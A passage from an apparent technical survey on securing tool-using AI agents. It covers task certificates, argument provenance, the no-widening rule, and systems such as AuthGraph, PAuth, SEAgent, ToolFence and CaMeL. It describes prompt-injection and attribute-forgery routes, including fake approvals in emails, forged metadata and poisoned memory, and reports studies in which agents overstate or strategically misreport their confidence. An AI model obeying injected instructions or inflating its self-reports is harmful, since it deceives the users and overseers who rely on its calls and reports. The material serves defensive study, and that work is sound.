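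The models' main weakness was extracting details. In a separate test of 55 requests, they identified the kind of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time, but the resource limits only 18% to 58% of the time. A certificate that contains "refund" but omits "4471" permits a refund on any order. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the shop could also avoid them by having an ordinary product screen create the certificate, which Zhu and Wang's design allows. If Maya starts the task from a button on the page for order 4471, no model has to interpret her request.

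### Other ways to derive a task's limits

Three other systems also keep the content the agent reads away from the model that writes the policy, but they differ in the input that model receives and how precisely it specifies the task.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) proposes a dual-graph defense called AuthGraph. A planning model, given only the user's prompt and the list of tools, writes an authorization graph, which contains the expected sequence of calls and the sources that may supply each sensitive argument. A second graph records what the agent actually did, and a checker compares the two. In the paper's example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and a hostile hotel listing tells the agent to book flight EVIL-123. The agent calls the expected booking tool, but the checker detects that the flight code didn't come from the flight search, the only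 permitted source. The same method would catch the false approval of $900, which comes from the email and not from the order database.

AuthGraph reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 40% to 1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Task completion without an attack fell only from 79% to 76%. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on argument sources, attacks succeeded 18% of the time. On a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the smaller GPT-4o-mini completed 50% of tasks without the defense and 37% with it. The design assumes that attackers can't change the tool descriptions, which the planner reads. AuthGraph also can't detect a false value in the approved source itself, such as a corrupted flight database. In unclear cases, the checker relies on a model to judge whether a call fits the task.

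*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system developed at Google that gives the policy-writing model more information. Developers choose which context to trust, such as file names and email addresses. The model uses this context and the user's request to write limits on each tool's arguments, with a reason for each limit, and conventional code enforces them. When a user named Alice asked the agent to reply to urgent work emails, the policy let it send messages only from Alice, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbade deleting any email. More context allows tighter limits but gives attackers more places to hide instructions, since even an email address can be long enough to contain one.

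An agent with Conseca completed 12 of 20 tasks on average, compared with 14 for an agent with no policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. These are early results from hand-made tasks and a single planted message.

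PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, is the most exact. Each service receives the user's signed task and uses its own language model to translate it into a short program, which the service never runs. Conventional code then extracts the calls that the service should expect and a formula for each argument. For Maya's refund, the expected call might be:

refund(4471, get_order(4471).value)

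The order service returns the $120 value in a signed "envelope" that also records which query produced it. The refund service checks the signature, evaluates the formula, and accepts only a refund of $120 on order 4471. It asks the user to approve any call that doesn't match, such as a $12 refund, even though the certificate allowed that amount.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 deliberately wrong calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool, or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 wrong calls. With the tasks' original wording, 71 of the 100 ran without asking the user anything. The other 29 left out details or pointed to information elsewhere, such as a request to add a colleague to "the necessary channels". After the researchers rewrote these tasks, all 100 ran without interruption. These results depend on users writing clear, complete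 tasks and reading them carefully before submitting them. Every service must also be able to run a language model and see the full text of the task, including parts that concern other services.

### Least privilege depends on the plan

The principle of least privilege is to grant only the permissions that a task needs. But an agent can often complete a task in several ways, and each may need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that could prepare a report either by using approved records on a local machine or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan even though the task can be completed without it. A system that minimizes permissions only after the agent has chosen a plan can therefore grant more than the task needs.

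They express the aim as finding a plan π such that:

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the user's goal, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it to at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set already granted. If several plans qualify, the system should weigh the access, disclosure, cost, and user effort each requires. If none qualifies, it can ask for a specific additional permission, offer a more limited result, or ask the user to clarify the goal.

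For Maya's refund, one plan reads order 4471 and refunds $120. Another first exports the customer's purchase history to check for earlier complaints. If Maya wants only the refund, the first plan is enough, and the certificate should omit the export. If the shop requires a fraud check, the first plan is not enough. The shop therefore has to define an adequate refund before it can determine the least privilege needed to make one. Some plans cannot be clearly ranked, such as when one reads more sensitive data internally and another discloses less sensitive data to an outside company.

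The agent may need to look at some data before it can tell which plans will work. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first and requiring separate approval for any permission beyond the current grant. For example, the shop could let the agent read order 4471 before the gateway adds permission to refund it.

AuthGraph and PAuth base their specifications on a particular plan. This makes deviations easier to detect but can block a harmless alternative. If the agent took the $120 from a signed invoice instead of the order service, PAuth would require Maya to approve the refund, because the value came from a different query.

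### When the task changes midway

Agents also learn things during a task that should change what they do. Zhou and Zhang distinguish resolving a choice the user left open from expanding the user's grant. If a user asks an agent to send a report to a partner's contact, the agent can use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice. Adding a second recipient because of an instruction in a document would expand the grant, and only someone with the authority to expand it can approve the change.

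In the same way, the order database can resolve the amount of Maya's refund. If the customer's email also asks for a refund on order 4472, the agent should ask Maya, even if the customer is entitled to that refund. Her reply is a new authenticated message, so the gateway can create a new certificate from it.

Zhu and Wang issue a certificate for each stage of a task. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves, the first certificate allows only searching and displaying. The gateway issues a certificate for the deletion after the user chooses a record. Certificates can also expire after a set number of conversational turns, so that an old request doesn't authorize actions after the conversation has moved on.

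AuthGraph can change its plan without asking the user again. The planner marks the steps after which the plan may need revision and lists the tools that a revised plan may use. After such a step, the planner reads the tool's output and writes the next part of the plan. This gives the agent more flexibility, but it also exposes the planner to text that an attacker may have written. The checker verifies that a revised plan uses only the listed tools, but an attacker can still influence how the agent uses them. Wang and colleagues treat the resulting harm as outside the defense's scope because the user chose to let the agent act on that text.

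A broad request can therefore remove much of the protection. If Maya wrote "deal with this customer's email", the list of tools could include refunds, and the planner would read the false approval of $900. The $150 ceiling would still stop that refund, but the task record would have no order number or amount to check a smaller refund against.

The user may also cancel the task. If Maya cancels at 14:05, the gateway can revoke the certificate and refuse further calls, but this doesn't stop a refund request the agent has already sent to the payment service. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system record any request whose outcome is unknown and ask the service what happened to it. Otherwise, if Maya restarted the task, the customer might receive two refunds.

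## What a statement written by the model may decide

If Maya writes only "deal with this customer's email", the task record can't limit the refund. Suppose the email falsely claims that a manager approved $140 for order 4471, which is worth $120. That sum is below the agent's $150 ceiling. The model repeats the claim in its tool call:

```
issue_refund(
  order: "4471",
  amount: 140,
  approved_sum: 140,
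  confidence: 0.95
)
```

The model wrote all these values, but a policy should treat them differently. The `amount` is an argument that sets the sum the tool will pay. The `approved_sum` is a claim that a manager made a decision. The `confidence` is the model's rating of its own work.

### Arguments that fix the effect

A policy can safely check `amount` against a limit, even though the model chose the value, because the tool pays the same amount that the policy checks. If the model writes $120, the policy compares $120 with the limits, and the tool pays $120 if the policy allows it.

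Wei and Xiong prove a general version of this. They assume that an enforcement point checks every call and has an accurate description of the effects each call can have. Text that the agent reads can then influence which permitted effects occur, but it can't cause effects that aren't permitted. The text reaches the enforcement point only through the call's arguments, which the enforcement point checks. The grant and the descriptions of effects are signed and arrive separately. A hostile email might still cause a $12 refund where $120 was due, or stop the agent from making one.

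The guarantee fails if the tool does something other than what the policy checked. The gateway might read 140 as cents while the tool reads it as dollars, or the tool might add the delivery charge after the check. It is safest for the gateway to pass on exactly the value it checked. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that does this for user approvals. A custodian holds the service's credentials and executes only the operation that the user approved. Another system, ZTAC, does something similar for names by working out which object a name refers to before the decision, then checking that the operation reaches that object.

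An argument that a model passes to a tool can be an assertion of fact. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes token claims, which the model can't manipulate, from tool inputs, which the model writes and the policy restricts to allowed values. This works for a refund amount. But one of the post's examples, meant to illustrate the order of evaluation, forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the tool call. The date is an assertion about when the customer placed the order, so a model could get around the rule by supplying a false one.

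An engineer can tell the two apart by asking whether the tool would do anything different if the value changed. If only the access decision would change, the value is an assertion, and the shop should get it from the order database.

### Assertions about the world

The approved sum must come from an independent source, which for the shop is the order database. This is true even if the format of the assertion is restricted. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow in which the question of whether a draft is approved for release can be answered only "yes" or "no". A "yes" carries little information but can still release confidential data, so the system must check that whoever answered had the authority to approve. Replacing the shop's `approved_sum` with a "manager approved" checkbox would create the same problem.

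The model's assertion can still help the server find the evidence. If the email gives an approval number, the model can pass it to the server, which looks it up and checks that a manager entered the approval, that it is for order 4471, and that it covers $140. The server will find no record for an invented number and will reject a genuine approval for another order. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking every claim that a model generates to the original evidence, partly because summaries leave out limits. A model could easily summarize a manager's note approving "$15 for the late delivery" as "a manager approved a refund".

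Some facts have no independent source. Suppose the shop pays up to $30 for damaged goods and the customer's email is the only evidence of damage. However accurately the model reads the email, any customer can get the money by writing that the goods were damaged. The shop should therefore decide whether it can afford to pay up to $30 to every customer who asks. If it can't, it needs other evidence, such as a carrier's report or a photograph that an employee has checked.

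### From the agent's proposal to the server's endorsement

An assertion can become a token claim once an issuer has verified it. Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, give the two forms different names so that a service can't confuse them. Their text is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. It was not an adopted standard, and it expired in September 2026. The process has three steps:

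1. The agent sends the authorization server a field called `agent_user_binding_proposal`, which contains the user's identity token and a token that identifies the agent's software. The draft describes this proposal as "not yet cryptographically endorsed". The agent also proposes a policy, such as permission to spend up to $50.
2. The server verifies both tokens and shows the user the proposed operation on a page that the server controls.
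3. If the user approves, the server issues a signed access token. It contains an `agent_identity` field, which records which agent acts for which user, a reference to the approved policy, and a record of what the user saw and clicked.

The agent signs its proposal too, but that signature shows only who sent it. A service should base its decision on `agent_identity`, which exists only after the server's checks.

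The proposed policy goes through the same process. In the draft's example, a user asks for "something cheap" and the agent interprets this as items under $50. The interpretation takes effect only after the user approves it. Liu and colleagues trust the agent's conventional code but not its language model, so the model can only suggest permissions.

This depends on the user reading the page and on the page describing the policy accurately. If the page showed a $50 limit while the policy allowed $500, the server would hold signed evidence of consent to a limit the user was never shown. A follow-on draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also warns that a compromised agent could submit a policy designed to exploit the software that evaluates it. The draft recommends that servers check a policy's syntax, limit its size, and restrict functions that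 access the network.

### Ratings of risk and confidence

No database holds the correct value of `confidence`, so the server can't look it up, and models tend to rate themselves too highly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three coding agents had true success rates of 22% to 35%, and all systematically overestimated their success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before they started. The average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on one benchmark and by 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on a harder one.

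Asking several agents to discuss the answer may not help. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents' confidence rose more during debates that ended in a wrong answer than during those that ended in a right one. Agents that were wrong still finished close to 90% confident.

Newer models may estimate their abilities better but still misreport them. In an experiment in *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told an agent its true chance of success on each task. The agent then chose what confidence to report to a user, who decided whether to delegate the task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was low. The setting was a simple game, but a policy that gives agents more freedom when they report high confidence creates the same incentive to overstate it.

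A policy can still use the model's confidence rating to become stricter, but high confidence should have no effect on the decision. If the model reports low confidence about which order the customer means, the gateway can send the refund request to a person for review. An attacker who tricks the model into reporting low confidence can delay refunds and waste reviewers' time, but can't obtain money this way.

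### The no-widening rule

Assertions and self-ratings are both model-generated claims, and one rule covers them: adding a model-generated claim must never turn a denial into a permit.

To state this formally, let x be the request together with every fact the server holds, and let m be the model's claims. The baseline decision b(x) ignores the claims, and the final decision d(x, m) may use them. For every x and m:

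b(x) = deny ⇒ d(x, m) = deny

Many gateways have a third outcome, review, which saves the call as a draft for a person to examine. If permit < review < deny, in order of strictness, the rule becomes:

d(x, m) ≥ b(x)

The arguments that determine what the tool does belong to x. Changing the amount from $140 to $120 can therefore turn a denial into a permit without breaking the rule, because the tool would then pay $120.

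The rule compares the final decision with the baseline, not with the decision the agent would get by leaving out a claim. For example, a shop might require the agent to state a reason for each refund and might send any call without one to review. Giving a reason could then change the decision from review to permit, but only if the server's own facts already justified a permit.

The table applies the rule to order 4471, worth $120, under Maya's broad request. The last row is the only one in which the database contains a manager's approval.

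| Amount | Model-generated claim | Baseline | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | None | Permit | Permit |
| $120 | "Confidence: 95%" | Permit | Permit |
| $120 | "Unsure which order the customer means" | Permit | Review |
| $140 | None | Deny | Deny |
| $140 | "A manager approved $140" | Deny | Deny |
| $140 | "Confidence: 99%" | Deny | Deny |
| $140, with a $140 approval in the database | "A manager approved $140" | Permit | Permit |

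In the last row, the database record justifies the refund, and the decision would be the same without the claim.

### Checking claims against the server's facts

Zhu and Wang (2026) build a system around this rule in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*. They replace the short written justification that agents often attach to a tool call with a form whose fields software can check, and they treat every entry as an untrusted claim. The gateway compares the entries with facts it already holds, including the intent certificate, which is their version of the task record.

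| The model states | The server compares it with | Result of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The tool, operation and target | The tool call, the certificate and a list of authorized tools | Deny |
| The largest amount, or the fields affected | The tool call and the certificate | Deny |
| The policy rules that apply | The current policy | Deny; review if missing |
| The untrusted content the agent relied on | The server's record of that content | Deny |
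| The level of risk | The server's own risk level | Review if the model understates it |
| The level of uncertainty | Nothing | Review if high |

Each comparison has one of four results. A match leads to "allow", a soft conflict to "review", and a hard conflict to "deny". If the server lacks the fact it needs, the result is "unknown", which also leads to review. If comparisons give different results, the strictest one applies. High-risk tools require at least a review.

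The gateway then combines three decisions: ordinary authorization (d₀), the claim check (d_E), and controls on the effect, such as a required confirmation (d_X):

d* = max(d₀, d_E, d_X)

The maximum can't be less strict than d₀, so the design satisfies the no-widening rule. A reviewer's approval doesn't bypass these checks either, because the gateway must look up the current facts and decide again before it executes the call.

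For numbers, the claim must cover the tool call and stay within the certificate:

amount in the call ≤ amount in the claim ≤ amount in the certificate

Suppose Maya had named order 4471, so that the certificate allows $120. The gateway denies a $140 call with a $140 claim because the claim exceeds the certificate. It denies a $140 call with a $120 claim because the claim doesn't cover the call. It also denies a $120 call with a $60 claim, even though the certificate allows that amount, because the model described a smaller refund than the one it tried to make.

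Sets of data fields follow the same pattern:

fields in the call ⊆ fields in the claim ⊆ fields in the certificate

If a user asks an agent to export customers' names and cities, the agent may claim both and export only the names, but it may not add email addresses.

### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 17 versions of each of eight tasks. The system denied all 96 scenarios with a hard contradiction and sent for review all 32 that had a soft conflict or incomplete evidence. When the gateway accepted any written justification, it allowed 60 of the 96 hard contradictions. Checking only the form's structure reduced this to 55, and comparing the claim with the tool call reduced it to 35. Adding the other comparisons, including those with the certificate and the current policy, reduced it to zero.

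The expected answers came from the same rules that the software implements, so the perfect score shows that the software follows its specification in these cases. It can't show whether the rules would stop an attack that Zhu and Wang didn't anticipate, whether a real server's facts would be correct, or how often a model would fill in the form wrongly.

They tested the last question with four open-weight models, each of which completed the form twice for 12 tasks. The models reached the expected decision in 71 of 96 attempts. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B did so every time. Nemotron 3 Nano 30B did so in 7 of its 24 attempts, largely because its output was malformed. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 16, and the hosting service failed in the other eight.

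After the models received feedback and tried again, 66 of 96 decisions matched, though further service failures caused most of the drop. When they had to repair deliberately faulty forms, 19 of 32 matched. A later version of the checker, applied to the saved forms, gave slightly lower figures of 70, 65 and 17.

None of the 64 attempts that should have been denied was allowed. However, the prompt gave the models the server's current facts and told them to describe the action truthfully, so the test mainly measured whether they could copy facts into a form. Stronger models would probably make fewer formatting errors.

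### What a claim without authority adds

For unauthorized calls, the server has little reason to consider a claim that can't grant permission, and should check the call directly. The condition on amounts already requires the call to be within the certificate, and the server can test that without asking the model.

In Zhu and Wang's test based on the AgentDojo benchmark, existing controls already held all 12 attacks for review. The full system denied them instead, which would spare reviewers the work. But the claims in this test accurately described the attackers' calls. The calls conflicted with the user's task, so the gateway could have denied them by comparing each call with the certificate. Zhu and Wang never tested a version that kept all the server's checks and removed only the claims, so their results don't show how much the claims contribute.

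A model's claim can help reveal a mistake when the call is authorized but the model seems confused. If the model calls for a $120 refund on order 4471 and the server's data permits it, only the model's claim that the refund is $60 shows that something has gone wrong. An admission of uncertainty can also reveal a problem with an authorized call. Auditors can use the record of claims to compare what the model said it was doing with what it did.

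These benefits apply more to mistakes than to attacks, because an attacker who controls the model's output can make the claim agree with the call. A model that fills in the form badly can also block or delay a legitimate refund. The check itself is fast, and in a small test on one machine, 95% of checks took less than about a third of a millisecond. The extra check may be worthwhile for a shop with accurate task records and a model that often misreads requests.

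## How content the agent reads can forge attributes

Attribute forgery means getting the decision point to accept a false value by any route. The no-widening rule prevents the model's own statements from granting access, but a false value can also reach the decision point in other ways, such as through a database field that customers can edit.

### Attribute forgery before AI agents

Rubio-Medrano, Claramunt and colleagues analyzed the problem in 2020, in *Proactive Risk Assessment for Preventing Attribute-Forgery Attacks to ABAC Policies*. An attacker can invent an entire attribute, change the value of an existing one, or compromise the system that issues it. The aim may be to force a permit, to force a denial that locks out a legitimate user, or to cause an error so that the system falls back on a policy that is easier to fool. (Attribute hiding, in which the attacker leaves out an attribute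 that would have caused a denial, needs no false value.)

Their example is a mobile app that opens for anyone who is at least 21, in the United States and using an Android phone, and also for anyone with the role "Admin". Their tool, RiskPol, estimates how easily an attacker could force a permit. A security officer gives each source of attributes a trust score, such as 1 for a sound source and 0 for a compromised one, and each attribute inherits its source's score. RiskPol then combines the scores:

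- For conditions joined by "and", it takes the highest score, on the reasoning that the attacker must defeat them all, including the best protected.
- For alternatives joined by "or", it takes the lowest score, because the attacker needs only one.

For the app, this gives:

score = min(max(age, location, phone), role)

The score stays at 1 if an attacker compromises only the source of the user's age, but falls to 0 if the attacker compromises the source of the role. Rule 2 of the refund policy has the same weakness as the Admin role, because it compares the amount with a single value, the approved sum. If the shop takes that sum from the tool call, the whole policy scores 0, no matter how reliable the sources for Rule 1 are.

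Rubio-Medrano and colleagues simulated compromised sources for a set of published policies. In a policy governing project reports, forging any one of three attributes was enough to force a permit decision. They suggest writing policies with fewer alternative conditions and more conditions that must all hold.

That advice is of limited use, because an attacker has to forge only the attributes that don't already satisfy the policy. A 19-year-old in Chicago with an Android phone needs to forge only an age, yet RiskPol would give the policy a score of 1. This is the normal case with agents, because an agent acts with its user's genuine token. When the customer's email falsely claims that a manager approved $140, Maya's role is genuine and the amount is below the agent's $150 ceiling. Adding conditions on role and amount to Rule 2 would raise its score without making the forgery harder. A safer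 calculation would leave out every condition that the attacker can satisfy without forging anything.

### Five routes through an agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two graphs that should be used together in access decisions. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. An email inbox appears in both because the agent needs permission to read it and it contains text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, text tracked in the provenance graph gets the agent to act with the user's authority, which is recorded in the delegation graph.

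A false attribute can enter through an agent by at least five routes:

| Route | Attribute affected | Refund example | Who should vouch for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that imitates the runtime's labels | Who made a statement | Part of the email looks like a notice from the shop's own system | The runtime, the software that feeds text to the model and knows where each piece came from |
| A fact that the model copies into an argument | The argument, such as an approved sum or a recipient | The model copies the false $900 approval | The order database |
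| A tool description that misstates what the tool does | The tool's operation and effects | An "address lookup" tool also changes the address | The employee who reviewed the tool |
| Resource metadata that outsiders can edit | The resource's category, owner or sensitivity | The customer sets the return category to "damaged", and a refund rule reads it | An employee or system with sole permission to write that field |
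| Stored memory | An approval or instruction from an earlier task | A saved note claims that Maya has approved all refunds for this customer | The server's task record |

Editable metadata is easy to overlook because the value can go straight from the database to the decision point without passing through the model. NIST's guide warns against letting subjects alter an object's attributes, but the customer is not the subject of Maya's request, so the shop must also check who can write each field its policy uses. The order database may hold a delivery note typed by the customer alongside approvals that only managers can enter.

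### Labels inside and outside the model's text

A runtime can mark retrieved text in the prompt as untrusted, a technique called spotlighting. But the marks and the text reach the model in the same stream, so the text can contain fake marks, and the model can ignore real ones. The runtime can instead store each item's origin in a separate field that the tool gateway reads and the model can't change.

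Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared defenses inside the prompt with checks outside the model. They wrote 13 tasks with 12 simulated tools, including email, files and industrial controls. They tested each defense in 156 attack episodes, using two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The strictest outside check, a task-bound monitor, allowed only the tool calls that the task authorized and controlled where confidential data could go.

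| Defense | Attack success, 1.5B | Attack success, 7B | Tasks completed without attack, 1.5B | Tasks completed without attack, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the models still attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, so nearly all the protection came from the monitor. It also helped the smaller model complete ordinary tasks by blocking that model's mistakes. The detector, a second prompt to the same model, did better than the monitor on the 7B model. However, the attack texts were fixed, and an attacker who could adjust the text to evade the detector might succeed much more often. The monitor's figures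 are also low partly because its permissions matched the study's definition of an authorized action.

One of the attackers that Aljumaily and colleagues define falsely claims authority, but they report no separate result for it. The closest evidence is a test of six ways to phrase an injected request, with 24 trials of each on the 1.5B model. When the text attributed the request to the document's owner, the model made the call the attacker wanted in 50% of trials, compared with 4% when the text imitated an urgent system notice. With so few trials, the true rate for the owner phrasing could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, but on this model it still worked far better than the system notice.

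All 14 attacks that got past the task-bound monitor came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attack made the report false. This kind of attack can forge an attribute for a later request. Suppose the support agent is allowed to add notes to an order, and the customer's email leads the agent to write that a manager approved $140. No money moves, but the next agent to open the order finds the approval in the order database. The shop should record who wrote each field, and its policy should accept an approval only if a manager wrote it.

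### Integrity and privacy labels

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use attribute-based policies to control how information moves between tools. Their system, SEAgent, published in January 2026, works in four steps:

1. Developers label each tool, agent and document database. An integrity label is either "trusted" or "unfiltered", and a privacy label is either "general" or "personal". Agents have only an integrity label. Tools also have labels for what they act on, what kind of action they perform, and how sensitive it is.
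2. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, agents and databases have passed information to which others.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with a set of rules. One rule denies a write or other action of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered content from an external tool could have led to it. Another denies sending email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.
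4. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

SEAgent also labels memory. When the agent retrieves a saved item, the item's original source goes back into the graph, so saving an instruction from a web page doesn't make it trustworthy.

SEAgent stopped every attack on AgentDojo, where 39% succeeded against an unprotected agent, and every attack on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions. But Ji and colleagues measured task completion on API-Bank, a benchmark that contains no attacks. In tasks that needed one tool, the agent made 75% of calls correctly with SEAgent and 70% without it. The figures were 71% and 79% with two tools, and 68% and 63% with three or more. SEAgent raised only two false alarms.

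These results don't measure how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish under the rules that stopped the attacks, and the refund example suggests that such rules could also block much legitimate work. The agent reads a customer's email, which is unfiltered external content, and then issues a refund, which is a sensitive action. SEAgent's rule would deny both the false $900 refund and the correct $120 refund, because it depends only on the email having come first. The shop could change the rule's outcome from "deny" to "ask", which SEAgent supports, but Maya would then have to confirm every refund that began with an email.

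### Checking where each argument came from

ToolFence, published in September 2026, is more selective because it traces individual arguments. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe the process as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model receives the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, and writes the permissions for the task.
2. For each sensitive argument, a permission either fixes the value, using the request or a trusted record, or names the tool and field that must supply it. The agent may choose other arguments freely.
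3. Conventional code takes each tool's effects from the reviewed list and discards anything the model wrote about them.
4. Before each call, the code checks the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses left.
5. If no permission covers a call, another model decides whether the user's request justifies a new one. It sees what kind of source each argument must come from, but not the proposed values. (SudoBench tests models on access decisions more generally.)

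For Maya's refund, the permission might be:

```
tool:         issue_refund
order:        "4471", fixed by Maya's request
amount:       from get_order, field "value"
approved_sum: from get_approval, field "amount"
uses:         1
```

If the model copies $900 from the email into `approved_sum`, the code doesn't find that value in the output of `get_approval` and refuses the call. The correct $120 refund goes through, even though the agent has read the same email. ToolFence also covers two of the other routes. The agent may see a tool description written by a third party, but permissions depend only on the reviewed list. An approval saved in memory grants no permissions, because every task starts with new ones.

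Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Where the attack enters | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, ToolFence | Tasks completed without attack, no defense | Tasks completed without attack, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21% | 0% | 66% | 64% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38% | 6% | 67% | 65% |
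| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40% | 4% | 72% | 67% |
| AgentLAB | Several records over a long task | 76% | 29% | 62% | 61% |

The 40% on ASB is weak evidence about memory, because attacks through memory alone succeeded less than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues added injected tool results to make the test harder. When they removed the argument checks in a test on Llama 3.3 70B, attack success on ASB rose from 5% to 24%. When they removed the option to grant new permissions, attack success barely changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44% to 36%. So the argument checks provide most of the security, while the new permissions let the agent take legitimate steps that the original plan omitted.

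The new permissions also help explain the 29% on AgentLAB. Its attacks spread their text over search results, emails and calendar entries until a harmful action looks like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then approve an overly broad permission.

### Following values through a program

CaMeL, an earlier design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks every value, not only the sensitive arguments. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy at every tool call. In the refund program, a sum taken from the email would still be labeled with the email as its source when it reached `issue_refund`.

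Fides, also from 2025, attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to data throughout the agent's work. As Zhou and Zhang explain, trusted code around each tool assigns the labels. In systems of this kind, a value computed from several inputs normally takes the lowest integrity among them:

integrity(f(x, y)) = min(integrity(x), integrity(y))

A sum that combines the order value with a figure from the email is therefore only as trustworthy as the email. A policy can make exceptions through "endorsement", which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. For example, the shop could endorse a customer's claim of damage after an employee checks a photograph.

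CaMeL's effect on task completion varies widely between tests. Aljumaily and colleagues cite the original result, in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended system. When Li and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-max, it stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed only 43% of tasks, against 66% without a defense. It also took about 13 times as long as the undefended agent, while their own system, ToolFence, took 1.6 times as long. Li and colleagues have an interest in that comparison, but they used the same model for both of CaMeL's roles and for the undefended agent. The two results probably differ because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing any of the data.

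Ji and colleagues also found a way to attack CaMeL without changing its program. In their smart-home example, the owner asks the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added text to the message that replaces the ID, and the agent lets the attacker in. Tracking the value doesn't help, because the ID came from the source the owner named. The policy would have to require an ID from a source that visitors can't write to, such as the household's list of residents.

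### Wrong labels and rewritten values

All these systems depend on somebody labeling the sources correctly. Ji and colleagues had a language model label 80 tools and compared its labels with human annotators' labels. Agreement was 0.95 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but only 0.77 for sensitivity. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while the annotators rated it moderate because it could lead users to phishing sites. SEAgent's main rule does not apply to low-sensitivity tools, so this error would have exempted the tool.

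People can make such errors too. SEAgent's two false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, which would stop the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let a stranger's text influence a health record.

Correct labels can still get lost when a model rewrites a value. ToolFence checks that an argument's value appears in the output of the approved tool. If Maya asks the agent to refund half of order 4471, the correct amount is $60, which appears nowhere in the order, so ToolFence would refuse the refund unless a trusted tool did the division. CaMeL handles this better because its program can divide the order value by two and keep track of the source.

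Content can also influence a choice without supplying any value. Suppose Maya lets the agent refund whichever of two orders arrived damaged, and the sender of the email lies about which one it was. The model takes a genuine order number and amount from the database, so tracing each argument to its source reveals nothing wrong. SEAgent would detect that the agent read the email before issuing the refund, but the same would be true of an accurate email, so acting on that signal would also interrupt legitimate refunds.

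The shop could use broad tracking only to decide which calls a person should review, while the monitor keeps its own limits. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this arrangement with a fully compromised model. Average harm on a ten-point scale was about 0.2 with perfect tracking and 0.69 with no tracking, the same as with the monitor alone. The simulation assumed an error rate for the reviewers, so the exact figures mean little, but under this arrangement a tracking failure can't remove the monitor's protection.

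### Source trust and source role

A genuine, accurate source can still have no authority over a decision. Suppose the shop's delivery company sends a signed message saying that order 4471 arrived three days late and that the customer should receive $140. The signature proves who sent the message, and the company is the best available source for the delivery date. But it has no authority to approve refunds, so the policy should use the date and ignore the $140.

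Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend recording which decisions each source may influence, in addition to where each statement came from. For an attribute a with value v, the condition is:

accept v for a only if source(v) is verified and source(v) ∈ authorities(a)

Here authorities(a) is the set of sources that may determine attribute a. For the delivery date, the set contains the delivery company. For the approved sum, it contains only managers. The shop can also give a source limited authority in advance. For instance, Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent could follow instructions from a manager's task list as long as the instructions only call for actions from a fixed set.

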